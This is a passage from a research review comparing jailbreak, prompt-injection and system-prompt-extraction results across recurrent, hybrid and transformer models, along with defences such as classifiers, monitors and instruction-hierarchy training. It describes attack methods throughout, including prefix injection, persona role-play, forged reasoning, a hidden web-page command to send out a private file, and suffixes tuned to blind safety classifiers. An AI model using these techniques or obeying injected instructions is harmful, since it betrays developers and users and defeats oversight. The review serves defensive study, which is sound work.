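Most of the models that Llewellyn and colleagues compared had not been trained to refuse anything. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) attacked chat models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests, including Mamba, RWKV, a hybrid and transformers. One kind of jailbreak succeeded 25% to 98% of the time, depending on the model. The lowest and highest rates were both for transformers, so these rates can't show that one architecture is safer than another.

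### Success rates before any defence

The attack, prefix injection, pushes the model to open its answer with words of agreement, which makes a refusal less likely to follow. The models generated up to 64 tokens per answer, and a safety model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, classified each answer as safe or unsafe. The last column gives the rate for harmful requests without a jailbreak, from separate runs.

| Model | Architecture | Prompts | Success with prefix injection (95% interval) | Success without a jailbreak |
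|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mamba | 200 | 98.0% (95.0–99.2) | 10.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Transformer | 100 | 98.0% (93.0–99.4) | 26.5% |
| RWKV-6 7B | RWKV | 40 | 47.5% (32.9–62.5) | 3.0% |
| Zamba2-7B | Hybrid | 60 | 31.7% (21.3–44.2) | 8.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 100 | 25.0% (17.5–34.3) | 2.5% |

The paper lists 100 prompts for Zamba2, but the rate and its interval fit 19 successes out of 60. The samples are too small to rank Zamba2 clearly against either RWKV-6 or Llama.

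The jailbreak rates of Mistral and Llama differ by 73 percentage points, although both are transformers of similar size. The spread is even wider with a third transformer, Qwen2.5-7B, on which the attacks almost never worked. Hybrids vary as much. Of the attacks on Zamba2-2.7B, 98.3% worked, about three times the rate for the 7-billion-parameter model in the same family.

Two other attacks allow a comparison of two Mamba models with two transformers. In persona role-play, the attacker asks the model to answer as a character who ignores the model's usual limits. In fictional framing, the attacker presents the harmful request as part of a story.

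| Model | Architecture | No jailbreak | Persona role-play | Fictional framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-Mamba-7B | Mamba | 10.5% | 81.5% | 87.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | Mamba | 0.0% | 13.0% | 56.0% |
| Mistral-7B | Transformer | 26.5% | 63.5% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Transformer | 2.5% | 0.5% | 19.5% |

On role-play jailbreaks, the two Mamba models average 47% and the two transformers 32%. But the Mamba models differ from each other by 68.5 points and the transformers by 63, so two models of each kind are far too few to attribute the 15-point gap between the averages to recurrence.

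Bosco and Srinivasan also used an automated search to write a hostile suffix for each request, placing the attack at the end of the prompt, where recency bias should help it most. With the same search settings, the suffixes succeeded 41% of the time on Mistral, 22% on Falcon-Mamba, 6.7% on Qwen2.5 and not at all on Llama. Falcon-Mamba's rate was therefore within the range of the transformers' rates. A different search produced a suffix that worked on Falcon-Mamba 97.5% of the time, but there was no matching test on a transformer.

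The rates also depend on the judge. A second safety model, ShieldGemma-9B, put Falcon-Mamba's rate under prefix injection at 78% instead of 98%. Two people labelled 300 answers from the study, and Llama-Guard's labels matched theirs on 94.8% of the 97 answers available for comparison, all from Falcon-Mamba. The five mismatches were all safe answers that Llama-Guard had marked as unsafe. In one experiment that altered RWKV-6 internally, Llama-Guard marked 32.3% of answers as unsafe, while the human raters put the rate at 5.9% in a sample of 17. RWKV-6's rate of 47.5% may therefore be too high.

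### What is known about the safety training

Differences in safety training could plausibly explain the spread, but Bosco and Srinivasan say little about how much each model received. They describe Llama as more heavily safety-tuned than Mistral, which fits the results. They also treat Falcon-Mamba and Falcon3-Mamba as safety-tuned, and say that RWKV-6 and Zamba2-7B each have only one safety-tuned release. A test of architecture would require matching the models by safety training, and the paper gives too little information to do that.

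Codestral-Mamba, a Mamba-2 model for writing code, had little safety training and rarely refused harmful requests, even though Bosco and Srinivasan could tell from its internal activity whether a request was harmful. When they tried to strengthen its tendency to refuse, the model either responded as before or produced gibberish.

### A similar signal without attention

While a model reads a prompt, each layer produces vectors of several thousand numbers. Bosco and Srinivasan trained a linear classifier on Llama's vectors to separate harmful from harmless prompts. The classifier multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. It can't be applied directly to Falcon-Mamba's vectors, because each model learns its own coordinates, and the same idea may lie in a different direction.

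They therefore ran the same prompts through both models and looked for a rotation that lined up the two sets of vectors:

R = argmin Σ_i ‖R x_i − z_i‖², with RᵀR = I

Here x_i is Llama's vector for prompt i and z_i is Falcon-Mamba's, after rescaling so that no single dimension dominates. The condition on R preserves all distances and angles, so R can rotate or reflect the whole set of points but can't stretch it to move harmful and harmless prompts farther apart.

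A classifier's AUROC is the probability that it scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. A score of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random guessing. After rotation, the classifier trained on Llama reached an AUROC of 1.00 on Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and Zamba2. Fitting the rotation to mismatched prompts lowered the scores to 0.33, 0.43 and 0.52, respectively.

A harder test used harmful and harmless prompts with similar wording and left out one of eight categories of harm at a time. On the omitted categories, the rotated Llama classifier and one trained directly on Falcon-Mamba both averaged 0.95. On discrimination, the hardest category, the rotated classifier scored 0.75 and the directly trained one scored 0.78.

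Bosco and Srinivasan conclude that the models share one representation. They argue that if the rotation had merely found Falcon-Mamba's own harm direction, the rotated classifier would not perform poorly on the same categories as Falcon-Mamba's classifier. That argument is weak, because a rotation can map any direction onto any other, and both classifiers score the same Falcon-Mamba vectors. Once their directions line up, they will automatically perform poorly on the same categories. A useful control would pair each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt, and each harmless one with a different harmless one. If the rotated classifier still worked, the match would reflect only the broad split between harmful and harmless prompts.

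The results show that models without attention separate harmful from harmless requests, and that a simple rotation can align this separation with a transformer's. Changing the signal that separates these requests inside a model changes how often it refuses, so the signal causally affects refusal.

In five base Mamba models with 130 million to 7 billion parameters, a classifier could separate harmful from harmless prompts before any safety training, with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99. This result and Codestral-Mamba's behaviour suggest that models learn to recognize harmful requests largely in pre-training, and that later training connects recognition to refusal. Falcon3-Mamba refused or safely answered every plain harmful request, so a recurrent model can learn that connection without attention.

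These jailbreak rates bear on the prediction by Wang and colleagues that instruction tuning and feedback training may not fix the weakness of state-space models. Such training can clearly give a state-space model firm behaviors, but refusal of harmful requests is stored in the weights, so it doesn't depend on the model retaining a rule from the start of the conversation.

### A defence that ties with a fixed refusal

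Bosco and Srinivasan used the signal to build a defence. A classifier checks the prompt once, and if it finds the prompt harmful, the software strengthens the refusal signal while the model writes its answer. This cut the success rate of prefix injection from 98.0% to 5.0% on Falcon-Mamba and from 98.0% to 14.0% on Mistral. On RWKV-6 the rate fell from 47.5% to 27.5%, but this result is less certain because the test used only 40 prompts.

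A much simpler defence works equally well. The software returns a fixed refusal whenever the same classifier flags the prompt. In a direct comparison on Falcon-Mamba, both defences cut attack success to zero. They also led the model to refuse more harmless requests, by nearly the same amount. On a difficult set of harmless requests that look dangerous, Falcon-Mamba refused 32.5% with no defence, 46.3% with the strengthened signal and 47.5% with the fixed refusal. Most of the added refusals come from the classifier, which wrongly flagged 21% of the set.

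The fixed refusal is the better choice for longer answers. When Bosco and Srinivasan let Falcon-Mamba write 256 tokens instead of 64, prefix injection succeeded 17.5% of the time despite the strengthened signal, and only 10.5% of the answers were coherent. A fixed message doesn't degrade this way. The researchers therefore present their method as evidence about the signal, not as a stronger defence.

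Both defences fail when the classifier misses an attack. On RWKV-6, a well-known role-play template reduced detection of harmful requests from 100% to zero. On Falcon-Mamba, a suffix tuned against the original classifier also reduced detection to zero, and attack success rose to 95%. Giving more weight to the most suspicious tokens restored detection, because harmless-looking text could no longer dilute the score. In Zamba2, a classifier that used the output of the Mamba layers flagged every harmless request wrapped in jailbreak wording, even after training on such examples.

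### The MLCommons benchmark

Bosco and Srinivasan tested a handful of attacks on mostly small models. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) covered more attacks and included much larger models. They tested eight open-weight systems with 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of 11 kinds of harm. Each system received the requests both in plain form and rewritten as jailbreaks. The results cover eleven attack methods, and every test was a single message.

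The attacks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%. This increase of 7.57 points is called the resilience gap. The three smallest systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones must average close to zero if each system counts equally.

Three of those larger systems had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe responses to the attacks than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues suggest that a system may refuse because it detects the style of a jailbreak, or may fail to interpret the rewritten request. They also suggest that the automated judge may have made mistakes, since it tended to label safe responses as unsafe. Llama-3.3-70B may have reacted similarly to suspicious wording in the test by Le Mercier and colleagues.

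These averages are not comparable with the 98% for Falcon-Mamba, because an average over eleven attacks can be low even if one of them nearly always works. Maple and colleagues selected requests that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of twelve systems in an earlier screening, then favoured those that most systems had answered safely. The 11.08% baseline therefore applies to this selection, not to harmful requests in general.

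The benchmark provides little evidence about recurrent models. Liquid AI's LFM2-24B-A2B is probably the only one of the eight systems that isn't a standard transformer, as the LFM2 family combines short convolutions with attention. A short convolution mixes each token with a few of its neighbours and, unlike Mamba, has no long-running memory. The model is also one of the three smallest systems, so the effects of its design would be hard to separate from those of its size and training.

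Qwen2.5-7B resisted nearly all of Bosco and Srinivasan's attacks, but its mean gap of 21 points puts it in the same group of three. That gap may be too high, because Maple and colleagues also used Qwen2.5-7B to generate one of the attacks and to choose attack settings. Still, a model's resistance to a few attacks is a poor guide to its resistance in general.

### Safety figures for Falcon-H1R

Falcon-H1R-7B is a version of the hybrid Falcon-H1 that writes out its reasoning before it answers. *Falcon-H1R* (Chaabane, Khanna et al., 2026) reports the developer's own safety tests of the model on 81,970 prompts. Llama-Guard-3-8B classified 98.19% of the final answers as safe. The model's instruction tuning included some safety examples, in a category that also covered general chat, instruction following and tool use.

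The jailbreak set from JailbreakBench, a public test collection, contains only 50 prompts. The model answered 45 of them (90%) safely. With such a small sample, the underlying failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 21%. The model did better on two larger sets of adversarial prompts, answering 98.19% of 30,966 prompts safely in one and 97.86% of 5,000 in the other. The overall average is a poor measure of how the model handles the hardest attacks, because it also includes many ordinary harmful requests.

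Chaabane and colleagues judged the reasoning separately and found that only 92.6% of it was safe, and only 80% for the 50 jailbreak prompts. They explain that the model may discuss harmful material while working out why it should refuse, and they advise care in showing the reasoning to users. A secret in a system prompt could be exposed in the same way if the model repeats it while reasoning about whether to reveal it.

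The safety tests show that a model with recurrent layers can refuse most harmful requests after suitable training. But they include no transformer with the same training, so we can't tell from them whether the hybrid design helped or hurt.

### Why jailbreak rates are indirect evidence

The garden-tool shop's discount code isn't dangerous, so safety training gives the assistant no reason to withhold it, and a classifier for harmful requests wouldn't flag an attempt to get it. The only instruction to keep it secret is in the system prompt.

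A Mamba model could therefore resist every jailbreak and still fail to retain the shop's rule after a long chat. Conversely, 98% of the prefix injections worked on Mistral, but it might keep the discount code secret if its developer had trained it to prioritize system instructions.

Jailbreak rates provide evidence about whether hostile wording can overcome trained behaviour. If a model stops refusing harmful requests when a user asks it to play a character, the same tactic may also make it break the shop's rules. But this has to be tested, because the training that teaches refusals may contain no examples of a user arguing with a system prompt.

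Bosco and Srinivasan measured whether purely recurrent chat models refuse harmful requests, not whether they obey a system prompt. Maple and colleagues exclude attempts to extract the system prompt. Zuo and colleagues report an instruction-following test of Falcon Mamba that includes no attempts to override the instructions.

To test this directly, researchers could give Falcon3-Mamba and RWKV-6 the shop's system prompt, then harmless conversation of varying length, and then requests for the discount code from a user who is entitled to it and from one who is not. Each model would need its own chat format. Bosco and Srinivasan initially left out RWKV-6's and wrongly concluded that strengthening the model's refusal signal had no effect.

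## Training transformers to rank the system prompt first

A transformer can look up any part of its system prompt while it writes an answer, so lost memory can't explain why users and documents can still get it to break the developer's rules. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) traces these failures to models identifying who is speaking mainly by how a text sounds and much less by the markers around it. Training on conflicts between sources makes a model follow the developer far more often, although attackers who adapt to the trained model still sometimes succeed. It is much less clear whether such training would work as well in a model that has no direct access to its early tokens.

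### How models infer who is speaking

Ye and colleagues measured this with role probes, which are linear classifiers that estimate each token's role from a model's internal vectors. They trained the probes on 250 passages of web text, placing each passage in turn inside the markers for five roles: system, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer, and tool output. Because the words were identical in all five versions, the probes could only learn how the markers affect the vectors. Ordinary conversations would be poor training data because text inside user markers nearly always sounds like a user as well.

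They then applied the probe to a conversation with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about growing tomatoes. On average, the probe assigned the model's reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning. This fell to 83% when the researchers removed all the markers. It was 85% again when they put the whole conversation inside user markers, and the probability that the reasoning came from the user was only 2%.

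A larger test used 200 real conversations and four models. The researchers put the users' messages inside tool-output markers to mimic a web page containing text that sounds like a user's request. The table gives the average probability that the text came from a user.

| Model | Inside user markers | Inside tool-output markers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
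| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

Nemotron-3-Nano is a hybrid, and its result falls between those of the transformers. Replacing most of the attention layers with Mamba-2 therefore doesn't seem to remove the cause of role confusion.

To test whether role confusion leads to successful attacks, Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to harmful requests. The added text imitates the reasoning a model writes before its answer and concludes that the request is allowed. Without it, six OpenAI models complied with at most 4% of the requests, whether these were plain or used standard jailbreaks. With it, three of the models complied more than 80% of the time, and three GPT-5 models complied between 17% and 52% of the time.

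The quality of the forged argument hardly mattered. Absurd justifications worked 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. But when another model rewrote the forgeries in ordinary prose without changing the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Those attacks are jailbreaks, but another experiment tested prompt injection. An agent had to summarize a web page that contained a hidden command to send out a private file. The researchers kept the command the same but varied the text around it, for example by claiming that the command came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command scored lowest on the probe's measure of similarity to user text, and 70% of the time when it scored highest.

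This is strong evidence that the role a model perceives predicts whether an attack will work. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' broader claim that role boundaries don't exist inside the model, because the tool-output markers did lower the user probability by 3 to 12 points, and a model could also store information about the markers in a form these probes don't detect. Wording that makes a command sound more like a user's might also make it more persuasive in some other way.

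Ye and colleagues found that text looks less like a system prompt to the model the later it comes, and that inserting system markers doesn't change this. They suggest this is why long system prompts lose authority towards the end. With a short system prompt, the effect should favour the developer, whose text comes first, whereas the recency bias that Wang and colleagues describe in state-space models would favour the attacker.

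### Following instructions and ranking them

Ordinary instruction tuning teaches a model to follow instructions, but unless some of the examples contain conflicts, it does little to teach the model to put the developer's instructions ahead of the user's. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with results from IHEval, a test in which system and user instructions either agree or conflict. Without reasoning first, the finished model Qwen3-14B scored 85.1% when the instructions agreed and 29.1% when they conflicted. The smaller Qwen3-8B scored 78.8% and 25.1%.

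These scores do not show whether instruction tuning makes a model easier to attack. It might, because a model that has learned to obey instructions may also obey an attacker's. But base models are vulnerable too. In Llewellyn and colleagues' translation test, the hidden instruction worked on two of them about 40% of the time. Measuring the effect of tuning would require running the same attacks on a base model and its tuned version, and all the Qwen3 models in this comparison had already been tuned.

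Training on feedback doesn't automatically teach a model to rank the system prompt first. When Zheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on conflict examples with random rewards, as a control, its IHEval score did not improve. Training on human preferences could help or hurt, depending on how often the preferred answer follows the system prompt. Safety training can also leave gaps. The gpt-oss models and o4-mini had learned to reason about safety policies before answering, but attacks using forged reasoning still succeeded against them more than 80% of the time.

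Results for finished models vary widely. McCauley and colleagues tested their 32 model configurations on conflicting instructions in tool output and on challenges from the user. The table shows compliance for ten of the configurations.

| Model | System rule against user | User's task against tool text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4, medium reasoning | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.5% | 97.0% |
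| Gemma 4 31B, with reasoning | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% |
| Grok 4.20, with reasoning | 92.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT 5 Mini, medium reasoning | 89.6% | 86.8% |
| GPT 4o | 85.7% | 61.7% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B-A3B | 71.6% | 16.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% |

Across all 32 models, compliance averaged 84.6% for system rules but only 69.6% against tool text. The two scores can differ widely for a single model, as they do for Grok. Compliance also varied with the kind of rule. Models kept to permitted topics and attitudes 93.8% of the time, but to limits on disclosure only 82.0% of the time. The garden-tool shop's rule about topics is therefore likely to hold better than its rule about the discount code.

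Developers can close some of this gap by wording the rule more carefully. On a matched set of direct requests, average compliance rose from 78.3% to 93.2% when the system prompt also included an instruction to ignore attempts to override the rule. Warnings about tool text helped less. The most detailed ones raised compliance from 63.4% to 76.2%, and warnings made almost no difference to the weakest models.

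### Building conflicts for training

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy in 2024 and trained a model on synthetic examples of it. OpenAI later added a developer level between system and user. The system level now belongs to the model's provider, so the garden-tool shop would put its rules at the developer level.

OpenAI's newer training set comes from Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*. They define obedience to the hierarchy with sets of responses. B_0 contains every possible response, and C_i contains the responses that would satisfy source i. Going from the highest-ranking source to the lowest,

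B_i = B_(i−1) ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap

B_i = B_(i−1) if they do not

The shop's secrecy rule removes every response that contains FERN20. If a customer asks for an answer in French, many of the remaining responses are in French, so the model should comply. If the customer asks for the code, no remaining response would satisfy the request, so the model should ignore it. Taken literally, the formula would also have the model ignore the request for French if the customer asks for both in one message, because each source has only one set of responses. Zheng and colleagues' scheme handles this case more sensibly by having the model reject the conflicting part and help with the rest.

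Each training task has a high-ranking instruction, a blank for the attacker's message and a short Python program that grades the response. The instruction might require the model to answer in valid JSON, use a certain word or keep a PIN secret. Guo and colleagues kept the tasks easy so that a failure would show poor ranking and not lack of skill. They graded with programs because a model in training can learn to exploit a language-model grader's mistakes. This ruled out tasks such as jailbreaks, which a simple program can't grade reliably.

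During training, a second model writes the message that goes in the blank. It tests drafts on the current version of the model being trained and revises them within a fixed budget, so the attacks get harder as the model improves. If the attacks were fixed, the model could memorize the answers.

A model could also score well by refusing whenever it sees a password. To prevent this, one of the four groups of tasks contains harmless requests that look forbidden, such as one for a password that the system prompt describes as not confidential. Refusing these requests counts as a failure. Guo and colleagues tested what happened without this group.

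| Training tasks | Average robustness to conflicts | Average score for avoiding over-refusal | Helpfulness on safety tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 94.1% | 95.0% | 77.3% |
| Without the harmless look-alikes | 95.7% | 83.1% | 61.3% |

The model trained without the look-alikes would turn away many more of a shop's honest customers, although it seems slightly better when judged on conflicts alone.

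### What the training changed in GPT-5-Mini

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on these tasks with reinforcement learning. They mixed in a small number of other tasks to preserve its general abilities.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 16 tests of the hierarchy | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| System against user, in varied conversations | 84% | 95% |
| System against developer, in varied conversations | 86% | 86% |
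| Developer against user, in a password game | 76% | 91% |
| OpenAI's internal test of injection in agents | 44% | 100% |
| CyberSecEval 2, a public security test | 88% | 91% |
| Preferred to OpenAI's o1 in chat | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

On average, the training removed almost two-thirds of the failures. Compliance in conflicts with the user also rose in the varied conversations, which, unlike some of the tests, don't resemble the training tasks. However, the trained model did worse in chat comparisons and on user preference, which the hierarchy tests don't measure.

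The effect extended to safety policies. With one in the system prompt, the trained model gave unsafe answers 0.7% of the time, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5-Mini, without becoming less helpful. Part of the improvement comes from the model following the policy in its prompt. This is closer to what the garden-tool shop needs than a refusal learned in training.

The perfect score on the internal injection test is limited evidence of resistance to injection, because OpenAI wrote those attacks in advance. Guo and colleagues also paid 127 people to attack the models and let them refine their messages. The attackers beat GPT-5-Mini in 36.2% of their assignments, averaging 33 attempts each, and the trained model in 11.7%, averaging 52 attempts each. Success per attempt fell from 1.5% to 0.4%. When a second instance of the trained model checked each response for violations, the attackers succeeded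 in 7.1% of their assignments.

Guo and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the finished defender. The attacker's success rate was low at first but rose with training. The same check on responses slowed this rise considerably.

Ye and colleagues argue that current defences teach models to memorize known attacks without changing how they perceive roles. The improvement on unfamiliar tasks suggests that GPT-5-Mini learned more than a list of attacks. But an attacker could still find new weaknesses, so it probably didn't learn a fully reliable way to tell which role a piece of text comes from. Role probes could help settle this, but they need the model's internal vectors, which OpenAI doesn't release for GPT-5-Mini.

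### Reasoning about which instruction prevails

Zheng and colleagues trained models to consider how the system and user instructions relate before answering. They started from an existing set of tasks whose answers a program can check, and had a language model rewrite half of the user messages to conflict with the system prompt. The resulting 7,192 examples contain no safety material. The table gives scores on the conflicting half of IHEval. For the third column, the system prompt included a hint to think about how the instructions relate and to give the system prompt precedence.

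| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning with hint | After training, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.2% | 32.1% | 34.3% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.1% | 34.8% | 46.5% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 29.1% | 40.7% | 47.8% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 42.9% | 71.1% | 91.0% | 92.5% |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 16.5% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% |

For the four smaller models, training added 17 to 23 points to the best untrained score. Qwen3.6 gained only 1.5 points, because the hint alone had already raised its score by 20. That model could already mostly rank the instructions when the hint told it to. General knowledge and mathematics scores stayed about the same or rose.

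McCauley and colleagues' results also suggest that reasoning helps. When they turned on reasoning in Gemma 4 26B, compliance with system rules rose from 84.4% to 91.2%, and resistance to tool text rose from 57.8% to 83.8%. However, attackers can imitate reasoning too. Forged reasoning works because the model gives more authority to text that resembles its own, so a model that relies on reasoning to rank instructions may be especially exposed to this attack.

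With safety rules in the system prompt, the training also made all five models better at resisting harmful jailbreaks, by 6 to 28 points over the strongest untrained setting on one test, but Phi-4-mini-reasoning became more vulnerable on a separate injection test. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they need more experiments to separate real resistance from over-refusal. Guo and colleagues raise the same concern about this training set and add that its attacks are fixed and relatively weak.

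### Distance and the three steps to a compliant answer

A reasoning model has to find the relevant instructions, decide which one prevails, and write an answer that fits that decision. In *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks*, Kariyappa and Suh (2026) used models' written reasoning to identify the first step that went wrong in each failed answer. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between the system rule and the user's conflicting request.

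Failures generally increased with distance, especially for rules about the form of the answer. In Gemma and Qwen3.6, more of the failures at long distances came from the first step, where the reasoning left out or misstated the system rule. On safety tasks, Claude's failures came mostly from the last step. In one such failure, a model noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal a secret code, then restated its instructions in another form and included the code. Written reasoning is an imperfect record of what a model computes, as Kariyappa and Suh acknowledge, so the counts for each step are approximate.

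They also ran a simpler test in which the system prompt required answers in English and the user asked for French. Gemma answered in English 61.7% of the time after one inserted exchange and never after eight. When asked whether the two instructions conflicted, it detected the conflict almost every time, however many exchanges had been inserted, so it could still read the rule even when it no longer applied it. Afendulev and colleagues saw something similar in hybrids that had only their KV cache.

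Distance can therefore weaken a system prompt even when attention keeps every token available. This makes it harder to attribute one architecture's failures to recency. A recurrent model that breaks an early rule may have lost the rule from its state, or, like Gemma, it may still have access to the rule but follow it less reliably because of the distance.

Kariyappa and Suh built two monitors that use the models' ability to detect conflicts and need no further training. One checks the input for conflicts while the model is writing its answer, and restarts the answer with a warning if it finds one. The other checks the finished draft and has the model rewrite it if the draft breaks a higher-ranking instruction. The draft check can also catch an answer that contradicts sound reasoning, but it delays every response.

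For Gemma, Claude and GPT-5.3, the better monitor reduced violations of system rules by 81% to 99%. With GPT-5.3, it prevented 86% of violations when the attacks were fixed, but only 45% when the attacker adapted to the defence. Guo and colleagues' human attackers succeeded less often against a monitored model, but the tasks and attackers differed too much to compare the results directly.

### Marking the source of every token

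Role markers appear only at the edges of a message, and the model has to carry that information across all the text in between. Wu and colleagues proposed a more direct method in 2024, called instructional segment embedding. The model learns one extra vector for each role, and the software adds it to the vector of every token from that source:

x_i = e(token_i) + r(role_i)

Here e is the token's usual vector and r is the vector for its source. As long as the software assigns roles correctly, every token a customer types gets the customer's vector, so an attacker can't change r by writing in the developer's style.

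The label makes the source easier to identify, but the model must still learn to act on it. Style could also outweigh the added vector in later layers, as it outweighs ordinary markers in Ye and colleagues' experiments. They suggest using role probes to test whether a defence changes how a model represents roles. Such probes could show whether the model still represents text in the customer's voice as the customer's when it carries the vector for tool output.

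Role embeddings might be particularly useful in a Mamba model, where each token's vector helps determine how much of the old state the model keeps. If the embeddings labeled the customer's tokens as such, the model could in principle learn to preserve the developer's rule while reading those tokens.

### Whether the gains carry over to recurrent models

The results for GPT-5-Mini don't test Wang and colleagues' prediction that training may not fix the weakness of state-space models. OpenAI has not published the model's architecture, but earlier GPT models were transformers, which keep early tokens readable. The smaller Qwen3 models and Phi-4-mini-reasoning are also transformers.

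Developers already train some hybrids to resist injection, as NVIDIA did with Nemotron 3 Ultra. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is probably a hybrid, like Qwen3.5, although Zheng and colleagues describe it only as a mixture of experts, a model that uses part of its weights for each token. If so, its score of 92.5% on conflicting instructions suggests that a model with many recurrent layers can rank the system prompt first in short tests.

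Kariyappa and Suh found that Qwen3.6's failures rose more sharply with distance than Gemma's, as expected if information fades in recurrent layers. But the two models were also trained differently, and Gemma's complete failure in the language test shows that attention doesn't prevent the problem.

Qwen 3 Next 80B-A3B, which is also probably a hybrid, did better in McCauley and colleagues' tests than the larger transformer Qwen 3 235B-A22B. Its compliance with direct system rules rose from 44.0% to 87.9% when the prompt included an instruction to ignore attempts to override them. Clearer wording could not have helped this much if the model had lost the rule, so most of its original failures probably came from not ranking the system prompt first. However, the prompts were short, and the model's attention layers still had access to them.

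A pure Mamba model would be a stricter test. Researchers could train Falcon3-Mamba and a transformer on the data released by Guo et al. and Zheng et al., then insert harmless exchanges as Kariyappa and Suh did. If both models followed the system prompt at short range but only Mamba failed after eight exchanges, fading would be a likely cause. If both declined together, the weakness would more likely lie in how models learn to rank instructions.

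## Keeping the system prompt secret

Instruction-hierarchy training made GPT-5-Mini better at keeping passwords secret, but most commercial applications still reveal their system prompts under attack. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports leaks in 1,064 of the 1,200 applications tested (89%). Many had explicit instructions not to disclose the prompt. Purely recurrent models might reproduce their prompts less accurately because they are worse at copying long passages, but training can remove much of that weakness. Nobody appears to have compared prompt extraction across architectures.

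### Leaks in 1,200 applications

Yang and colleagues chose 200 applications from each of six platforms: OpenAI's GPT Store, Quora's Poe, ByteDance's Coze, and the agent platforms of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. They aimed for a range of popularity, functions and categories. They took attack messages from public security collections and sent each message to every application ten times, because a model's answers vary.

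The researchers had no original prompts to compare with the outputs. When a developer had left contact details, they asked the developer whether the output matched the real prompt. Otherwise, they counted an output as a leak only if the same content appeared in at least seven of the ten responses to one message and two researchers then agreed that it was a leak.

Consistency is weaker evidence than a developer's confirmation, because a model could repeatedly generate the same plausible but false prompt. The seven-in-ten rule also misses prompts that leak only occasionally, even though an attacker needs just one success.

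Leak rates ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across the anonymized platforms. The table shows what the leaked prompts contained, with approximate counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Content | Share of leaking applications | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions and operating rules | 100% | 1,064 |
| Details of workflows and tools | 5.1% | 54 |
| Material from a private knowledge base | 4.7% | 50 |
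| Developer's personal details | 2.9% | 31 |
| Access secrets, such as service keys | 1.6% | 17 |
| Internal rules for resisting attacks | 0.8% | 9 |

Access secrets were rare but the most serious. A popular travel-planning application had a key for a mapping service in its system prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could have used the service on the developer's account. The developer cancelled the key after Yang and colleagues reported the leak.

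### Orders not to disclose the prompt

About 52% of the leaking applications, or about 553, had written instructions not to reveal the prompt. That figure alone can't show how much the instructions helped, because the researchers could not read the prompts that didn't leak. But even if all 136 applications that didn't leak had such instructions, about 80% of the applications with instructions would still have leaked.

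*Just Ask* (2026) found much the same when it used a coding agent to extract system prompts from 41 commercial models. The agent succeeded with all of them, judged by the consistency of the extracted text. Simple orders to keep the prompt secret gave minimal protection. Describing known kinds of attack in the system prompt helped somewhat more, reducing the quality of the extracted text by 18.4%.

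To find out why orders fail, Yang and colleagues measured attention in three transformers while they answered attacks. They compared the average attention on the order's tokens, A_def, with that on the attack's tokens, A_adv:

defence attention ratio = A_def / (A_def + A_adv)

The ratio tended to be lower in successful attacks, even at the first token of the answer. The attack's keys matched the model's queries slightly better, and the exponential in the attention formula turned small differences in scores into large differences in weight. For example, raising a score by 1 makes its weight 2.7 times as large relative to the others.

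Yang and colleagues call this attention drift and treat it as a root cause of leaks. They measured a correlation, mostly in the last layer. If earlier layers have already determined that the model will comply, it may attend to the request for that reason, so low attention to the secrecy instruction could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

### The proposed defence

Their defence, AREA, adds a short series of trained vectors after the order and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The vectors are trained to raise attention to the order, produce a fixed refusal in response to attacks, and keep ordinary answers close to those the model gives without the defence.

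Yang and colleagues tested it with 50 realistic system prompts. A language model scored leakage and the usefulness of ordinary answers from 1 to 10. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Usefulness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Written order only | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptObfuscation, which replaces the prompt's text with trained vectors | 1.12 | 5.34 |
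| SysVec, which replaces it with a vector inside the model | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

AREA prevented most of the leakage but made the model slightly less useful, and results were similar for the other two models. This doesn't confirm the attention explanation, because AREA also trains the refusal directly.

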